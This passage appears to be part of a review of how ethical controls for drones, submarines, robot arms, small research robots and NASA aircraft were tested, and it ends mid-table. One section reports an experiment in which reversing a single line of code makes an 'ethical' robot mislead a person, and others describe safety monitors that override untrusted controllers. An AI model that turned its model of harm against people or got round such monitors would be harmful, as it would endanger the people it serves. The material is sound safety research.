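The other scenario tested how the governor searched for a position from which to release a bomb. An enemy convoy had stopped near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. No prohibition ruled out the attack altogether, and a rule of engagement required the drone to attack convoys. The governor rejected a release position from which the bomb would have damaged the hospital. It eventually found one that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi, and it allowed the attack because the rules permitted limited collateral damage.

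These runs verified that the governor could apply its rules in the right order and search for a less harmful option, but not that the rules themselves were right. A military lawyer might object to the risk to the taxi, and the program could not settle that disagreement. The result also depended on invented weapon data. In one sample, the bomb could harm civilians up to 2,000 feet away but damage buildings only within 500 feet. The demonstration did not check the assumptions that determine whether people inside an undamaged apartment building are safe.

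The simulation also handled most of the perception. The drone is designed to assign a certainty to each identification and compare it with a threshold, but in both scenarios it identified the enemy confidently. Arkin's team called accurate identification a major assumption of their research. At a real funeral, the drone would have to distinguish soldiers from other mourners. It would also have to determine that the site was a cemetery, which the map specified in the simulation.

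Errors in this information can prevent a rule from being applied even when its logic is correct. If the map omits the cemetery, the evidence generator has no basis for reporting a cultural landmark, and the system does not apply the prohibition. Neither scenario included such an error, but engineers could test for this in software by deleting the cemetery or moving the hospital 200 metres on the drone's map. They would need real sensors and real maps to find out how often such errors would occur.

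The demonstrations also did not establish whether the governor could decide in time. Searching through weapons and release positions takes time, and a convoy travelling at 50 km/h moves about 14 metres each second. A release position that would have spared the hospital may no longer do so by the time the search ends. The veto was a message between programs, so the tests could not show whether it would reach a real weapon's release mechanism.

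MissionLab can control real robots as well as simulated ones, according to *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment (ARO)*, the project page of Arkin's Mobile Robot Lab. A natural next step would have been to test the governor on a small ground robot with a lamp in place of a weapon. The governor would have had to identify targets through a real camera and keep the lamp off when it vetoed an attack.

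### Writing ethical rules into a mission

In *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, Brutzman, Davis and colleagues at NPS (2013) argue that a commander who is legally responsible for a robot has to be able to understand its orders. They object to approaches that depend on artificial moral reasoning, citing Arkin's work, including the idea of a robotic counterpart to guilt. This criticism fits Arkin's wider research better than it fits his 2009 governor, which also applies written rules. The larger difference between the two projects is when they apply those rules. Arkin's governor judges each attack as it comes up, while NPS attaches constraints to the mission itself, so that people can rehearse it before launch.

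An NPS mission is a sequence of goals, and the orders specify what the vehicle does after each result. For years, the researchers have used a mission for an unmanned submarine as an example.

| Goal | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search Area A | Go to goal 2 | Go to goal 3 |
| 2. Take a sample from Area A | Go to goal 3 | Go to goal 5 |
| 3. Search Area B | Go to goal 4 | Go to goal 4 |
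| 4. Meet another vehicle in Area C | Go to goal 5 | Go to goal 5 |
| 5. Return for recovery | Mission complete | Mission aborted |

The planners then add constraints. All safety equipment must work throughout the mission. During the first four goals, the submarine must stay 1,000 metres from shipping lanes or at least 20 metres deep. It must also be able to detect surface ships within 5,000 metres.

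The researchers first treated a broken constraint as an ordinary failure, but later gave it a separate outcome because the two can require different responses. It makes sense for the submarine to try Area B after searching Area A and finding nothing, but another search may be a bad idea if it had to stop because its safety equipment broke. In one rehearsal of the later version, a constraint violation in Area A sends the submarine straight to the meeting in Area C.

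This structure makes thorough testing possible. The mission in the table has no loops, so the submarine attempts each goal at most once, and there are only 18 possible sequences of success and failure. With three possible outcomes per goal, there can be at most 3⁵, or 243, sequences. A person can rehearse them by playing the part of the submarine. The program announces a goal, the tester types the outcome, and the program announces the next one. The next goal depends only on the outcomes typed, so a tester who tries every sequence knows exactly how the mission will branch.

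The 2013 paper contains a discrepancy that such a rehearsal can catch. Under one constraint, the submarine should go to goal 4 if it can't search Area A ethically. In the recorded test, the tester answers that an ethical search is impossible, and the program moves on to Area B, which is goal 3 in the mission's list. This may be just a numbering mistake, but a commander would want to resolve it before launch.

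Rehearsal can't cover everything that could happen within a goal. A goal such as "Search Area A" may involve moving forward, meeting an obstacle and turning back many times, and nobody can test every possible seabed. The NPS design therefore sets a time limit. If the search exceeds it, the search counts as a failure, and the mission continues along a branch the planners have already checked.

The rehearsals also don't test whether the vehicle can detect a violation. Brutzman and colleagues require every ethical question to have a definite answer, which can come from a person, a simulation or the vehicle's sensors. In the ethical test runs they present, a person typed "yes" or "no". A real submarine would have to work out whether it could still detect ships at 5,000 metres, even though it can't observe the ships it misses. If a ship approaches at 10 m/s and the submarine must stay 1,000 metres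 away, detecting the ship at 5,000 metres gives the submarine 400 seconds to respond. It has only 50 seconds if noisy water has cut the detection range to 1,500 metres.

### What logical validation can prove

The researchers later added an automated check of the orders. Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020), in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, a report by NPS and the defence company Raytheon, describe a "Mission Execution Ontology". An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines concepts, such as "goal" and "constraint", and how they relate to each other. The method has three steps:

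1. Planners write the mission in a structured language that both people and computers can read.
2. Software converts the mission into simple statements linking two things, such as a goal and the goal that follows it. A reasoning program checks these statements for contradictions, and the planners can run queries on them.
3. The planners run the mission in a simulation, revise it and repeat the process.

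These checks can prove that the orders are in the correct format and don't contradict the ontology's definitions. A query can also reveal that a goal leads back to itself, which might trap the vehicle in a loop. Without these checks, a typing error in an order could go unnoticed until the vehicle is far out at sea.

A mission can pass all these checks and still be unethical. If the planners forget to protect hospital ships, the remaining orders may still be consistent. NPS's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, the project's website, lists the queries the team has run on its missions. These queries find the starting goal, list the branches after each goal and look for goals that follow themselves. The website describes checks for missing ethical constraints as future work, although a 2022 abstract on the same page says the ontology already ensures compliance with ethical constraints.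 The listed queries test only the structure of missions, so they do not support the abstract's claim.

Even a query for missing constraints would need people to list the constraints that each mission requires. The computer could then check each mission against that list. This would help catch rules that had been forgotten, but not rules that nobody had thought of.

### Rescue, pirates and a false warship

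The 2020 report applies the method to four naval missions of increasing difficulty. An unmanned vehicle helps recover a sailor who has fallen overboard, tracks a distant lifeboat, defends a merchant ship from pirates, or guards a naval force against an enemy that uses deception.

The team developed the rescue mission furthest. *Sailor Overboard, 8 Phases* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019) diagrams it. The vehicle launches and heads for the best estimate of the sailor's location, searching if the position is uncertain. If it meets an unexpected problem, it halts and waits for orders. By 2020, the team had run the mission interactively, with a person supplying the outcomes, and laid it out in the AUV Workbench simulator.

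In the deception mission, which raises the hardest ethical question, an enemy makes a hospital ship appear to give off a warship's electronic signals. In one version, the defending vehicles react to the signals immediately and attack the hospital ship, which would be a war crime. In the other, they compare the signals with other information about the ship and need a person's permission before using lethal force. They don't receive permission, so they report the threat and search for the real enemy.

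This comparison gives a good reason to require human approval, but it is weak evidence that the approval would work, because the designers decided in advance that the additional information would expose the deception. A real commander might see the same false signals and have two minutes to decide. Testing whether commanders would detect the deception would require realistic sensor data and participants who did not already know the signals were false, which is closer to validation than to checking a mission's logic.

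The simulations were also incomplete. Brutzman and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they still needed to demonstrate the full method for all the missions, and they listed automatic testing of every outcome as future work. Some of this work followed in December 2020, when, according to NPS, the developer Jon Cefalu presented a Python program that could run through every variation of a mission and detect loops. Cefalu also connected the pirate mission to a text adventure game run by the language model GPT-3. The game's responses were sometimes outlandish, but they could present a mission with events that its planners had not considered.

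### NPS vehicles at sea

NPS tested real unmanned submarines at sea, starting in the 1990s with the Phoenix, which was about six feet long, in Monterey Bay. A larger vehicle, the Aries, followed in the 2000s. Both used an early form of the control system that the ethical missions later built on, with one layer choosing goals and lower layers steering the vehicle. The researchers could check every possible outcome of the Aries's missions before sending it out. But according to the 2020 report, neither submarine enforced ethical constraints while it was running, so the sea trials are evidence only for the underlying control system.

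Moving to hardware on the Phoenix also exposed problems that a rehearsal with a person typing answers would not have revealed. The vehicle's original onboard computer could not run the program that chose the mission's goals, so the team added a second computer and connected the two with a network cable. They had to test this connection in a water tank before going to sea. They found the arrangement cumbersome and gave the Aries a single computer with a new goal-selection program.

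The ethical version had not reached that stage by 2021. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman and Blais, 2021), a one-page project summary, reported tests and simulations and said that the team was building towards field experiments. The 2020 report recommends that the Navy qualify unmanned vehicles much as it qualifies sailors. A vehicle would begin with rescues close to a ship and work up to missions that may involve lethal force against a deceptive enemy. The report also recommends including hardware in the loop in these tests, which could show whether a real vehicle recognises a constraint violation in time to take the right branch.

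### A learned governor for robot arms

Arkin's governor and the NPS missions use human-written rules. The robot-arm governor in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, published in March 2026, uses a language model in place of most such rules. Its tests leave the same gap between a decision on a computer and an action by a machine.

The governor reads a written description of the task that the arm is about to perform. A small language model, DistilBERT, estimates the probability that the task is unsafe. The developers trained it on ETHICS, a collection of short descriptions of everyday actions that people have labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. The governor then calculates a risk score:

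R = 0.6p + 0.2U + 0.2V

Here p is the probability that the task is unsafe. U is the model's uncertainty, which equals one minus the larger of its probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe". V is the variance of those two probabilities. If R is below a chosen threshold, the arm performs the task. Otherwise, the governor overrides the command and moves the arm to a safe pose.

In some worked examples, the formula makes the governor only slightly more cautious when the model is unsure. The examples use the sample variance, which fits the range of scores in the paper.

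| Probability of "unsafe" | 0.6p | 0.2U | 0.2V | Risk score R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.064 | 0.144 |
| 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.000 | 0.400 |
| 0.9 | 0.540 | 0.020 | 0.064 | 0.624 |

Uncertainty is highest when the model assigns equal probability to both categories, but the variance is then zero, so the last two terms partly cancel out. With only two categories, R always rises when p rises. Any threshold for R is therefore equivalent to some threshold for p, and the governor would make the same decisions using the model's probability alone.

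Its performance therefore depends on the language model, which was right about 73% of the time on 2,782 descriptions held back from training.

| Correct label | Model said acceptable | Model said unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 1,173 | 324 |
| Unsafe | 419 | 866 |

The model missed 419 of the 1,285 unsafe descriptions, about a third. It also wrongly flagged 324 of the 1,497 acceptable ones, about 22%. A lower threshold would catch more unsafe tasks but would also stop the arm more often when nothing was wrong.

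The training results suggest that the model partly memorised its examples. Its error measure fell from about 0.62 to below 0.05 on the training data but rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75 on the held-back data. The paper describes this behaviour as consistent with a conservative safety filter. That is hard to accept, because a conservative filter should rarely let unsafe tasks through, and the unsafe tasks this one missed outnumbered its false alarms.

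The robot tests also used written descriptions. The paper reports that tasks with a risk of physical harm consistently received high scores and triggered the safe pose in simulation, but it leaves trials on real robots to future work. It calls the system "real-time" but doesn't report how long a decision takes on a robot's own computer. The developers would need to measure this before relying on the governor to stop an arm.

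A written description can also leave out the danger. "Pick up the cup" sounds harmless, and the governor would probably approve it even if a child's hand were next to the cup. The developers intend the governor to judge the purpose of a task and leave physical hazards to other safety systems, so a realistic test would have to include those systems. It would also have to check the movement that follows an override, because an arm holding a hot drink over a patient might cause an injury by moving to its safe pose. A test that ends when the program prints "override" would count that as a success.

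## The Bristol ethical robots

In 2014, researchers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in England let an ethical control steer a real robot. None of the military controls steered a real vehicle with its ethical rules switched on. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small wheeled robot that leaves its route to keep another robot, standing in for a person, out of a hole. Unlike Arkin's governor, which acted only when the drone proposed an attack, the Bristol control also has to act when the danger is unrelated to the robot's own plans, because someone could get hurt if the robot simply continued on its route.

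### The consequence engine

The control relies on a consequence engine, a simulator that predicts the outcome of each of the robot's possible next actions. It runs continuously while the robot is moving, in a loop:

1. It copies the current positions and headings of the robot and the person into the simulator, which already contains a map of the hazards.
2. It takes one possible action, such as "go to this point", and simulates the next ten seconds. It assumes that the person will keep walking in a straight line at the same speed.
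3. It scores how dangerous the outcome is for the robot and for the person.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for about 30 actions.
5. A layer of safety and ethical logic compares the scores and, if necessary, changes the action that the robot's ordinary controller would have chosen.

The loop runs every half second. *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (Winfield and Blackmore, 2021) reports that the simulated robot runs an exact copy of the real robot's controller, so the prediction includes the robot's own behaviours, such as swerving around obstacles.

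The number of actions the engine can compare depends on computing speed. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could simulate 300 seconds, enough for 30 actions of ten seconds each. If the engine simulated each action for 20 seconds, it could compare only 15. On a computer a tenth as fast, it could compare only three ten-second actions.

Winfield and colleagues explain the scoring with an example in which a robot and a person both approach a hole. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

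| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

Under the rule, if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here the person's scores differ, so the robot goes ahead right and bumps into her. If the robot were too far away to help, all four of her scores would be 10, and it would choose an action that is safe for itself instead of driving into the hole.

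If two actions protect the person equally well but one of them destroys the robot, the rule's second branch allows both, because it does not use the robot's score.

### One stand-in and a hole

The team tested the engine on e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots designed for teaching. The arena measured 2.2 by 1.8 metres, and the hole was a virtual square with 60 cm sides. The ethical robot received the hole's position as data. A second e-puck, standing in for the person, had no information about the hole and drove straight towards it.

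The scoring in these trials was more complicated than the table. The team laid a 6-by-5 grid of possible destinations over the area around the hole and the robot's goal. Destinations closer to the goal scored better. When the simulator predicted that the stand-in would fall, a second, stronger term favoured destinations close to the stand-in. The robot added the terms and chose the destination with the best total. With suitable weights, this method reproduces the rule's priorities.

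In the first trial, the ethical robot was alone, and the direct route to its goal ran through the hole. It drove around the hole every time. In the second trial, it set off along the same route. When the engine predicted that the stand-in would fall, the ethical robot turned and drove into the stand-in's path. The stand-in swerved away from the hole, and the ethical robot went on to its goal. It saved the stand-in on every run, though the paper gives the number of runs only as "a number of experiments".

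The stand-in did not drive perfectly straight, so the engine's predictions were always slightly wrong, but frequent updates made up for this. The stand-in moved about 7 cm per second, or 3.5 cm between predictions, and the remaining error shrank as the two robots got closer.

The rescue also depended on the stand-in's infrared sensors, which made it turn away from anything close by. The ethical robot used that reaction to steer it. A person might step over a small robot in the way and carry on towards the hole. The trial shows that the engine could predict a danger and get a real robot to the right place in time, but it does not show that a person would respond as the stand-in did.

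### Two stand-ins and a dithering robot

The team then added a second stand-in. Both stand-ins started at the same distance from the hole and drove towards it, so the ethical robot had no reason to prefer either. Alan Winfield's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014) gives the results of the 33 runs.

| Stand-ins saved | Runs | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14 | 42% |
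| One | 16 | 48% |
| Both | 3 | 9% |

In 19 of the 33 runs (about 58%), the robot saved at least one stand-in. In the other 14, it had enough time to save one but saved neither. Videos of these failures showed that it had set off towards one stand-in, turned towards the other almost immediately, and lost too much time to reach either.

Winfield calls this dithering. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, explains that the engine can change the robot's decision every half second. It starts each prediction afresh and keeps no record of which rescue the robot has begun. If one stand-in seems in slightly more danger now and the other does half a second later, the robot turns back. Both stand-ins move 7 cm closer to the hole for each second lost this way. The frequent fresh predictions that corrected the prediction errors in the second trial therefore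 also let the robot dither in the third.

The successes came from small, unplanned differences in where and when the robots started, which sometimes let the engine detect one danger clearly before the other. The ethical robot then committed to the first rescue and occasionally had time for the second. In a software simulation with identical starts and no random variation, every run would have ended the same way, and the team might have concluded that the robot always fails or always succeeds. A programmer can add random variation to a simulation but has to guess how much real robots would vary.

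The 58% is still a poor guide to how often such a robot would save someone. The team chose starting positions that made the choice as even as possible, and real emergencies are rarely so balanced. If one stand-in had started half a metre further back, the robot would probably have saved at least one far more often. In any case, 33 runs would give only a rough rate. The trial is better evidence of one way the control can fail.

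The team could have written a rule for choosing between the stand-ins, but they thought ethicists should decide on such a rule, not engineers. That is reasonable for a rule that ranks people, such as "save the child first". A simpler way to stop the dithering is to make the robot finish the rescue it has started unless the other becomes much more urgent. This is also an ethical choice, because it favours whoever the robot happened to detect first, but few people would prefer a robot that saves nobody.

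Two robots that each predict the other's movements can also get in each other's way. Winfield and Blackmore describe an experiment in which two robots, each with its own consequence engine, had to pass each other. In about one run in five, both turned into the same space and did a short "dance", like two pedestrians on a pavement, before they got past. The stand-ins for people in the rescue trials made no predictions. A real person would also try to predict the robot's movements, which could make the robot's straight-line prediction less reliable.

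### Humanoid robots and Asimov's laws

The Bristol laboratory next moved to Naos, humanoid robots about 60 cm tall. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) gave one Nao an "ethical layer" based on the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. Under these laws, a robot must not harm a person or let one come to harm, must obey people unless that would break the first law, and must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. The researchers used the laws because they are short, well known and in a clear order, but did not recommend them for real robots.

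A second Nao played the person. The arena contained two small tables, and the researchers labelled one of them dangerous.

| Experiment | Situation | What the ethical robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Its goal was the dangerous table, and the person stood still | Went to the safe table |
| Obedience | The same, but the person ordered it to the dangerous table | Went to the dangerous table |
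| Human safety | The person walked towards the dangerous table | Stopped the person, then went to its own goal |
| Human safety and obedience | The same, but the person had ordered the robot to the safe table | Stopped the person, then obeyed |

Together, the four experiments check the priority order of the laws. Running the same code throughout, the robot protected itself when nothing else was at stake, risked itself to obey, and postponed obeying to protect someone. These results verify the robot's behavior against the laws. Validation would have to establish whether owners would want an expensive robot to walk into danger because a visitor told it to.

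The layer calculated safety from the predicted final distance to the dangerous table, d, in metres:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Safety is 0.08 at the table, 0.5 at 25 cm and 0.92 at half a metre. If an action would leave the person with a safety of 0.75 or less (within about 36 cm of the table), the action's score was that value alone, regardless of the robot's own safety or any order. Otherwise, the score depended on the robot's safety and whether it was obeying. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the constants in the formula arbitrarily and report that other values gave similar behaviour.

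This version considered at most five destinations instead of about 30: the two tables and three points on the person's predicted path, minus any the robot could not reach before the person. The robot also switched to a new action only if its score beat the next best by at least 0.2, which stopped it from changing course over tiny differences. Such a margin might reduce dithering when two people are in danger, but none of the Nao experiments included that situation.

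Because the ordinary controller offers so few destinations, the ethical layer depends heavily on which ones it includes. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* points out that the controller must already be taking ethics into account when it suggests places to intercept someone. If it left those places out, the ethical layer could not choose them, however good its rules were.

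### What was real and what the laboratory supplied

All these tests were physical trials, but the laboratory replaced much of what a working robot would have to do for itself.

| | Wheeled robots | Nao humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Another e-puck | Another, slower Nao |
| The hazard | A virtual hole, known to the robot in advance | A position that the researchers labelled dangerous |
| Locating the person | A motion-tracking system | Four overhead cameras and reflective markers on the robots' helmets |
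| Computing | A laptop, connected by Wi-Fi | A desktop computer, connected by Wi-Fi, in at least some of the trials |
| What the robot did itself | Drove, and avoided nearby obstacles with its own infrared sensors | Walked, and recognised spoken orders |

The Bristol arrangement was nearly the reverse of a hardware-in-the-loop bench, because real robots moved on a real floor but relied on external equipment for perception and computing power. It could therefore reveal problems with movement and timing between the robots, but not whether an e-puck's own camera would have found the person. It also did not test the engine on the e-puck's onboard computer. Winfield and colleagues used the laptop because the simulator needed more power than that computer had.

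The overhead cameras tracked the Naos' positions 30 times a second, and the arena had nothing like a crowd or a dark corridor. In a hospital, a robot would have to recognise a patient, estimate which way she was walking and identify a hazard that nobody had labelled. An error in any of these would enter the simulator in the first step of the loop and make the engine's predictions wrong.

The test speeds also favoured the ethical robot. It could walk at 8 cm per second, while the Nao that played the person walked at up to 3 cm per second, and its ethical layer made about one decision per second. A person walking at 1.2 metres per second is 40 times as fast as the stand-in and would cover 1.2 metres between decisions. Even with perfect rules, the same robot would almost never reach the person in time. Engineers could test a faster ethical layer on a bench by feeding its real computer simulated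 people moving at a normal walking pace.

### Turning the robot against the person

A robot that can predict what will hurt someone can also use that prediction to hurt them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, demonstrated this with a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two positions on the floor replaced the cups and served as buttons, one correct and one wrong. The ethical Nao knew which was correct, but the Nao playing the person did not.

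The ethical robot could do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either button. For each option, it predicted where the "person" would end up and scored the result with the earlier distance formula, now measured from the wrong button. Pointing worked because the researchers had programmed the person to follow the robot's advice.

The behaviour depended on a single line of code, which set the value q of each option:

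- ethical robot: q = the person's score
- competitive robot: q = the robot's own score
- aggressive robot: q = minus the person's score

A worked example shows the effect of the minus sign. It assumes that the buttons are at least a metre apart.

| Person is heading for | Robot's option | Person's score | Value to ethical robot | Value to aggressive robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong button | Do nothing | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
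| Wrong button | Point to correct button | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Correct button | Do nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Correct button | Point to wrong button | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.08 |

Each robot chooses the option with the higher value. The ethical robot corrects a person who is heading for the wrong button and otherwise leaves her alone. The aggressive robot lets her make mistakes and misleads her when she is about to win. The real Naos behaved this way in the trials. The competitive robot ignored the person and went to the correct button, sometimes blocking her way.

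Vanderelst and Winfield admit that the result is "hardly surprising", since helping and harming someone both require knowing what is good for them. They argue that someone who hacks an ordinary robot still has to work out how to make it dangerous. An explicitly ethical robot leaves the attacker much less to do, because it already contains a model of harm and a few rules that direct its behaviour. They also worry about dishonest manufacturers and about owners who can adjust the ethical settings. They conclude that these risks raise serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars.

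Their position had hardened since an earlier version of the paper, Vanderelst and Winfield's *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), which described the same experiments but still called ethical robots a pragmatic way to prevent harm and emphasized regulation. The two versions also differ on a technical safeguard, in which a robot checks its ethical rules against a secure server. If the check failed, the robot would be disabled in the 2016 version but would carry on without explicit ethics in the 2018 version. Disabling it seems safer for a robot in a corridor, but a car that shuts down on a motorway creates a new danger. Vanderelst and Winfield don't expect the check to stop a determined attacker in either version.

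The experiment supports part of this argument by showing that one changed line is enough. But the researchers changed the line themselves, with full access to the code. They did not test how hard it would be for an outsider to get that access, and the size of the risk depends on this. A driverless car without an ethical layer also predicts where pedestrians will be, and someone who could rewrite its software could misuse those predictions too. The case against ethical layers is strongest where the layer gives the robot knowledge it would otherwise lack, such as which advice a patient tends to trust.

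The finding also suggests a simple fault-injection test, in which engineers reverse the sign of the ethical control's score and check whether any other part of the robot detects the change. A separate monitor with a fixed rule, such as a minimum distance from people, would catch some of the resulting behaviour, but not a robot pointing someone to the wrong button.

### Proving the decision logic

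Trials can only sample the situations a robot might meet. Formal verification uses mathematics or exhaustive search to show that a system has a stated property in every case a model covers. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Winfield applied it to the consequence engine in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015). They used a model checker, a program that searches every possible path through another program for one that breaks the property.

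The checker could not analyse the wheeled robots' original software, so the researchers rewrote the engine in a form it could analyse. They replaced the sum of weighted terms with a sequence of filters. The engine first keeps the actions with the least severe outcomes for people, then narrows those to the ones with the least severe outcomes for the robot. The robot therefore avoids destroying itself when another action protects the person equally well, which settles the case the 2014 rule left open.

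The researchers also had to simplify the world, because a physical arena has infinitely many positions and a model checker needs a finite number. They used a 5 by 5 grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each of two people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

The checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that nobody ever fell into the hole, because a person could fall in when the hole lay between them and the robot and the robot had no safe way through. The researchers therefore tried a narrower property, that a person in danger never falls in if the robot has a safe path to them. The checker proved this for both people.

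The proof for the second person held partly by luck. When both people were in danger at once, there should have been cases where the robot could reach either person but had to abandon the other. None arose, because the robot's first move always took it to the same far corner, which left the hole between it and the second person. If the robot had chosen randomly among equally good first moves, the result would have been different.

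The model also gave very different success rates from the physical trials.

| | Grid model | Physical trials |
|---|---|---|
| Saved at least one person | 100% | 58% |
| Saved both | 28% | 9% |

The grid model could not reproduce the dithering, the most important failure in the physical trials. Its robot completes any move in one step, so it is never halfway to one person when it turns towards the other. The researchers had removed travel time from the model to make the proof possible.

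The researchers then checked the engine alone, so that the result would not depend on the grid. They gave it four abstract actions and let each have any combination of four outcomes: the person falls in, the robot falls in, the person has a collision, or the robot has a collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 16⁴, or 65,536, for all four, which is too many to cover in physical trials. The engine chose an action that it predicted would put the person in the hole only when it predicted the same result for all the other actions.

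The proof covers only predicted outcomes. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the person will stop at the edge, the engine can let her fall without violating the property. The proof also takes the order of priorities as given and considers one action at a time, so the engine might choose a safe move that leaves it with only bad ones. The physical trials tested the predictions and the movement together, but only from a few starting positions.

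The program that the researchers verified also differed from the one that had controlled the robots. In a later study with Naos, *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues reduced this difference. They wrote the ethical decisions as explicit rules in Python, the language that ran the robot, and built a tool that automatically translated those rules for the model checker. They also moved the search for places to intercept a person into the ethical layer, which no longer relied on the ordinary controller to suggest them.

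The researchers proved each of three properties based on Asimov's laws in less than a minute when there were two possible actions to compare. With three actions, they gave up after a week. They succeeded only after assuming that if A is safer than B and B is safer than C, then A is safer than C. Each proof then took between 64 and 77 hours. They suggest monitoring such assumptions while the robot is running, because the proofs no longer apply if an assumption fails.

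One trial in the same study exposed an error that the proofs could not detect. The robot misjudged how long it would take to walk to the person's path, but the proofs took its estimates of distance and time as inputs and checked only what it decided to do with them. The misjudgement made the robot approach from the side instead of getting in front, though it still stopped the person because it kept updating its plan. With an extra rule that favoured places where it would arrive early and wait, it reached the path in time.

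## NASA's Moral Compass for autonomous aircraft

In 2017, engineers at NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center in California tested an ethical control on a hardware-in-the-loop bench and then flew it. Neither the military projects nor the Bristol trials had done both. NASA's system uses several monitors, each of which can take over the aircraft to prevent one kind of accident. When their commands conflict, a component called the Moral Compass selects which monitor gets control.

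The system grew out of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014. If an F-16 is about to hit the ground and the pilot does not react to a warning, Auto GCAS locks the controls, flies a recovery manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot. NASA credits it with saving 11 pilots.

### Run-time assurance and its standard

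Auto GCAS is an example of run-time assurance, with the pilot in place of the untrusted controller. Aviation authorities normally require evidence of how each piece of flight software was designed and checked. Developers may not be able to supply this for a neural network, or for a commercial product whose source code they can't see. Run-time assurance lets them use such a component without fully certifying it, if they certify the parts that keep it within safe limits.

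ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually called F3269, is an industry standard for this design. It divides the trusted part into four components:

1. An input manager checks the sensor data for errors and inconsistencies.
2. A safety monitor uses the checked data to judge whether the aircraft is about to cross a boundary.
3. A switch takes control away from the untrusted function when the monitor tells it to.
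4. A recovery function flies the aircraft to safety.

The monitor has to act early enough for the recovery to work. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,100 feet per minute, or about 18 feet per second. If the system takes two seconds to respond and the aircraft loses another 150 feet while pulling up, the monitor must act at 187 feet or higher. With a 40-foot margin, it would act at 227 feet. A much larger margin would be safer in theory, but the system would then interrupt safe low flying, and pilots might switch it off. NASA's engineers made "do not impede the pilot" a design goal for this reason.

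In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the thinking behind the second edition of the standard, which they helped to write. The trusted components must meet the same assurance level that the untrusted function would otherwise have needed. Wherever the untrusted function operates, a monitor must be able to detect danger and a recovery must be able to deal with it. If the only recovery is a climb, for example, the aircraft has no recovery when an engine fails. The designers must then add another recovery or forbid flights where an engine failure would be dangerous.

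The first edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), drew on NASA's work. NASA researchers had been discussing Auto GCAS with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, and shared their findings with the group writing the standard. The second edition added designs with several monitors. It requires designers to provide clear logic for choosing between monitors but doesn't prescribe that logic. Nagarajan and colleagues call for more research on how to make this choice.

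The standard also doesn't cover integrating software with hardware, which developers have to handle separately. It includes an example of a timing requirement, but engineers still need a HIL bench to check that the real processor meets it.

### Separate monitors and one switch

NASA's version of run-time assurance is the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA). Mark Skoog, who led the work, explained it in the Aviation Week podcast *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021). A single monitor that watched for every hazard would become as hard to certify as the AI it supervised, so his team gave each hazard its own monitor. Skoog compared this to a pilot who assesses the ground, then nearby traffic.

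The main functions each have a narrow task:

- Ground collision avoidance predicts the path of several escape manoeuvres and compares them with a terrain map.
- Air collision avoidance does the same for other aircraft.
- A geofence keeps the aircraft inside its permitted airspace.
- A forced-landing system chooses somewhere to come down if the aircraft can't continue.

Each monitor requests a manoeuvre, and a program called a coupler translates the request into commands for the aircraft's autopilot. To move EVAA to a different aircraft, engineers mainly have to replace the coupler and the model of how the aircraft manoeuvres.

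Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* describes two further additions to the published standard. An integrity manager checks the system's health and incoming data. A second switch activates emergency functions, such as forced landing, when something has failed. The ordinary monitors keep working during the emergency, so an aircraft gliding towards a field can still avoid another aircraft.

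Two monitors can request opposite turns, so each monitor calculates the consequence of being denied control, using "rules of behavior" that weight different kinds of harm. It sends the result to the Moral Compass, which gives control to the monitor reporting the highest consequence. The Moral Compass makes no further judgement about right and wrong. According to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*, the rules put people before property and property before the mission. In some circumstances, EVAA may let an unpiloted aircraft be damaged or destroyed to avoid a piloted one.

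### A conflict between two monitors

In a hypothetical example, a delivery drone is flying beside a hill on its left when a light aircraft carrying two people approaches from the right. The air-traffic monitor requests a left turn, and the ground monitor requests a right turn. Suppose the rules weight a human death at 1,000 and the loss of the drone at 10, and each monitor multiplies the weight of the harm by its probability.

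| Monitor | If it is denied control | Calculation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
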